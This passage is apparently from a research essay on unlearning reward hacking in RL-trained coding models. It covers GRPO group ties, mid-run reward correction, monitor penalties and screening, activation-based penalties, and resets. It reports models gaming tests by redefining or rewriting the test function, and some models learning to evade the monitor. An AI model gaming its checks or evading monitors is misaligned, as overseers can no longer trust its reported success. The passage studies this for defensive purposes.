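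Garg and colleagues saw a stronger version of this effect in a control task where a car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. Halfway through training, they swapped the left and right actions. The learner still predicted a return of about −200, but the actual returns were now much lower. With the alternative estimator, this mismatch made the policy more random, and the policy recovered. With the ordinary estimator and the settings that had worked best before the swap, the policy did not recover in the remaining 100,000 steps. Adding a bonus for randomness did not seem to help the ordinary estimator. The difference between the estimators was smaller in a second control task.

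### A penalty that falls on the whole group

GRPO computes its baseline from the current group of responses alone. Suppose every response in a group is the exploit and earns the same reward, and the designer subtracts a penalty c from each. The penalty lowers every reward and the group mean by the same amount, so every advantage stays at zero whether c is 1 or 1,000. The policy can't learn from the penalty until it samples a response that earns a different reward. With 256 responses per step, the average wait for a response that avoids the exploit is about 4 steps if its probability is 0.1%, but about 3,900 steps if its probability is one in a million.

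If one response in a group of 16 is honest and successful and the other 15 are penalised exploits, the honest response has an advantage of 3.87. Any lone success in a group of 16 has the same advantage, so a larger penalty does not help here either.

But frozen groups also don't deepen the commitment before the correction. In a bandit, the honest share therefore falls only roughly as 1/t, and would reach one in a million only after a very long run. In a network, shared weights could make it fall faster.

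The policy also needs honest responses that score higher than the exploit, and if the penalty is too small, there may be none. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) uses a reward of 0.5 points for code that compiles and another 3 for passing the tests, with a standard penalty of 3. An exploit that the monitor catches therefore scores 0.5, the same as an honest attempt that compiles but fails the tests. A group that contains only these two kinds of response still gives no learning signal. With a penalty of 6, the exploit would score −2.5, and even failed honest attempts would gain probability relative to it. However, a false alarm would then take 6 points from an honest response instead of 3.

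In 12 of their 670 runs, the responses collapsed to almost no reward. The rewards were all equal, so all the advantages became zero. These policies had not settled on the exploit, but they show that a GRPO run can reach a state in which the reward no longer changes the policy.

### Correcting the reward in mid-run

Beigi and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model on competition problems. They based the reward on an incomplete set of tests that left three ways to cheat, and used a complete set to measure whether solutions worked. They counted a response as an exploit if it scored at least 80% on the incomplete set and less than 10% on the complete one. Exploits reached a sustained 25% of responses at step 164. Around step 180, when exploits made up 40% of responses, the researchers copied the model and continued training the copies under different rewards.

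In one copy, the reward was changed to use the complete tests. Exploits fell from 40% to 6% of responses within 20 steps and then to 3%, while solutions that passed both sets of tests recovered toward 49%. An exploit that has spread can therefore decline quickly once it is no longer rewarded.

The exploits also returned quickly. After 80 steps with the correct reward, Beigi and colleagues restored the flawed one, and exploits were back at 25% after 22 steps, compared with 164 in the original run. They connect this to a second measurement, in which they periodically showed the model a fixed set of exploits and asked whether each one solved the task, whether it would pass a limited set of tests, and by what mechanism. The share of exploits for which the model answered all three questions clearly stayed near 73% under the correct reward, even though the model had largely stopped using them.

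The exploits that survived correct training, at 3% of responses, could explain the fast relapse on their own. Under the growth equation from the *Beam Model Technical Report*, if exploits take 22 steps to go from 3% to 25%, they would take 164 steps to reach 25% from about 0.4%. The surviving exploits could therefore account for the whole difference if the original run started near 0.4%. The softmax also explains why some exploits survived, since an arm's probability changes slowly when the arm is rare, which slows an exploit's removal as well as its discovery.

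Another copy of the model received random rewards. Exploits made up only 4% to 7% of its responses, and the share of exploits it could explain fell back toward its initial 15%. The bandit analysis does not explain this return to the old behaviour, because random rewards favour no arm on average and should have made a bandit policy drift. The study does not identify the cause.

This experiment is good evidence that reversal is possible, but it does not test a policy that the exploit dominates. At step 180, fewer than half of the responses were exploits. If problems were equally easy to exploit, about one in 1,500 groups of eight would consist only of exploits. The correct reward also gave partial credit for each test passed, which makes tied rewards within a group even rarer. All the copies came from one checkpoint, so we don't know how much the recovery would vary between runs.

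### Interventions from the first step

*Steering RL Training*, an earlier and smaller comparison published in December 2025 by the three researchers who ran the 670 runs, tests two ways to use a monitor that flags exploits. One subtracts a penalty from the reward for flagged responses, and the other, called screening, leaves those responses out of the update. With a perfect monitor, both stopped the exploit from taking over, and the models solved at least as many problems as one trained without the loophole. Both interventions ran from the start of training, so the comparison tests prevention rather than unlearning.

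Even when used for prevention, screening was less reliable in longer runs. In the first comparison, with three runs of 200 steps, models trained with perfect screening exploited the loophole in 0.9% of test answers. In the follow-up, with ten runs of 400 steps, the exploit took over in four. As in most *SimHack* runs, the exploit was to redefine the function that tests the solution. The perfect monitor flagged a response only if it redefined this function and its solution was wrong. Correct solutions that also redefined the function stayed in the training data and earned full reward, so redefining it became more common.

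The same problem could arise after an exploit has taken over the policy. If the designer closes the loophole, a correct solution still earns full reward even if it includes a useless attempt to replace the tests. Training then restores correct answers without removing these attempts, which would earn reward again if a similar loophole opened.

Penalties from realistic monitors also failed in most runs of the follow-up. Wong and colleagues calculate that, under a monitor that is right 90% of the time, exploiting earns 0.8 points on average, while an honest attempt earns about 1.25 if it succeeds 35% of the time. By the same arithmetic, honest attempts earn 0.2 points plus 3 times their success rate, so the two are equal at a success rate of 20%, which is roughly the share of hard training problems the model solved before training. If the model solves fewer problems than that honestly by the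 time of a late correction with such a monitor, exploiting would still earn more, and the correction could fail for that reason alone.

The penalty can also hide the problem instead of solving it, since some of the penalised models learned to evade the monitor.

Honest success again protected against the exploit. Without any monitor, the exploit took over in all ten runs on the hard problems but in only six of ten on an easier set, where the model started with a success rate of 49%. Little changed when Wong and colleagues extended the runs on easier problems from 400 to 800 steps. Honest behaviour therefore seems able to persist for a long time, but these results don't show whether it can return after the exploit has taken over.

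Wu and Tang prevent takeovers by using the model's internal activity. They compare this activity on sentences about taking shortcuts and on matched sentences about doing the job properly, and call the resulting direction "shortcut". During training, they remove some or all of the reward from responses that score above their group's average in this direction. The table shows the results for the stronger of two versions. Wu and Tang measured exploits when the model could rewrite the tests, and measured correct solutions when it couldn't.

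| Model | Exploits, no intervention | Exploits, with intervention | Problems solved, no intervention | Problems solved, with intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 99.9% | 24.9% | 1.2% | 12.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.9% | 15.1% | 1.9% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 79.0% | 18.1% | 11.5% | 20.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.2% | 16.0% | 14.0% | 24.5% |

(The paper states that the score comes from the last token of the prompt. All responses in a group share the same prompt and would therefore have the same score, so the penalty would never apply. The score presumably comes from the response.)

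This method would probably be less useful once exploits have taken over. It compares each response with the rest of its group, so in a group that contains only exploits, it penalises those with above-average scores. That breaks the tie by favouring some exploits over others, but it does not bring back honest attempts.

*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study, tested a penalty on how far the policy's probabilities drift from those of the starting model. The researchers trained four models with 7 to 120 billion parameters on programming problems with three loopholes. The prompt described the loopholes and told the models not to use them. The penalty's weight was set to 0, 0.005 or 0.02 from the start of training, and every model learned to exploit the loopholes under most of these weights.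 In a wider comparison with one model, a weaker penalty led to earlier exploitation, so the penalty seems to delay exploitation without reliably preventing it.

In some of Golechha and colleagues' long runs, the model also lost the exploit without any correction. The reward collapsed to nearly zero, and with further training the model learned to exploit again, this time more robustly. They have no explanation for this. Since the reward function never changed, these runs don't show what a correction would do, but they suggest that an exploit's temporary disappearance doesn't prove the model has unlearned it.

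### Bringing honest responses back

Correcting the reward may be enough for a policy to unlearn an exploit. The Phi-4-mini model in the table exploited the loophole in 99.9% of its test answers, but it still solved 1.2% of the problems when it could no longer rewrite the tests. If the same rate held in training, a step of 256 responses would contain about three correct solutions, each with a large advantage in its group. The model also seems to have kept its programming ability. It solved 57% of HumanEval, a separate set of programming problems, compared with 68% for a version trained without the loophole. We therefore expect that this model would recover if the reward were corrected, but Wu and Tang did not test this.

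If successful honest responses are too rare for that, the designer has to restore them another way, most directly by returning to a checkpoint from before the takeover and continuing with the corrected reward. This brings back the old probabilities of all behaviours but discards the training done since. In the original run by Beigi and colleagues, the share of solutions that really worked peaked at 49% near step 100 and later fell to 12%, so a reset would have lost little of value. But after a reset the policy can still rediscover any loopholes that the designer has missed, much as the models in the masking experiments by Lyu and colleagues moved on to another exploit within 10 or 20 steps. None of the studies in this section tested a reset.

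Adding examples of the lost behaviour works even if the policy never samples it, because a supervised update on an honest example raises that arm's logit directly. With two arms, each example lowers the log odds of the exploit by about 2η while the honest arm is rare. At η = 0.1, it takes about 30 examples to bring odds of 200 to 1 back to even, compared with roughly 1,000 rounds if the policy has to sample the honest arm itself. For odds of a million to 1, it takes about 75 examples, compared with millions of rounds.

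The fine-tuning by Lyu and colleagues and the replay method of d'Aliberti and colleagues both made rare responses more common in this way, but neither team tried it after an exploit had taken over. The designer has to check the examples, because data from Khalifa and colleagues suggest that even a few cheating solutions among them can bring the exploit back.

A pull toward the starting model has the advantage that it still acts when all the rewards in a group are equal. But it is weak at the usual settings. With two arms and exact gradients, it has the same effect as a difference in reward of

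$$\beta\,(L - L_0)$$

where β is the weight of the pull, L is the current logarithm of the odds in favour of the exploit, and L₀ is its value in the starting model. Suppose the odds have gone from 1 to 1,000 against the exploit to 1,000 to 1 in its favour, so that L − L₀ is 13.8. Both Wong and colleagues and Wu and Tang used a weight of 0.001, which makes the pull equivalent to a reward difference of 0.014. An honest arm that pays 1 more than the exploit would reverse the odds about 70 times as fast. At a weight of 0.02, the largest in the UK institute's main comparison, the equivalent difference is 0.28, which is enough to matter. A pull this strong would also hold back whatever useful skills the model has learned since the start. And it can only restore honest behaviour that the starting model already had.
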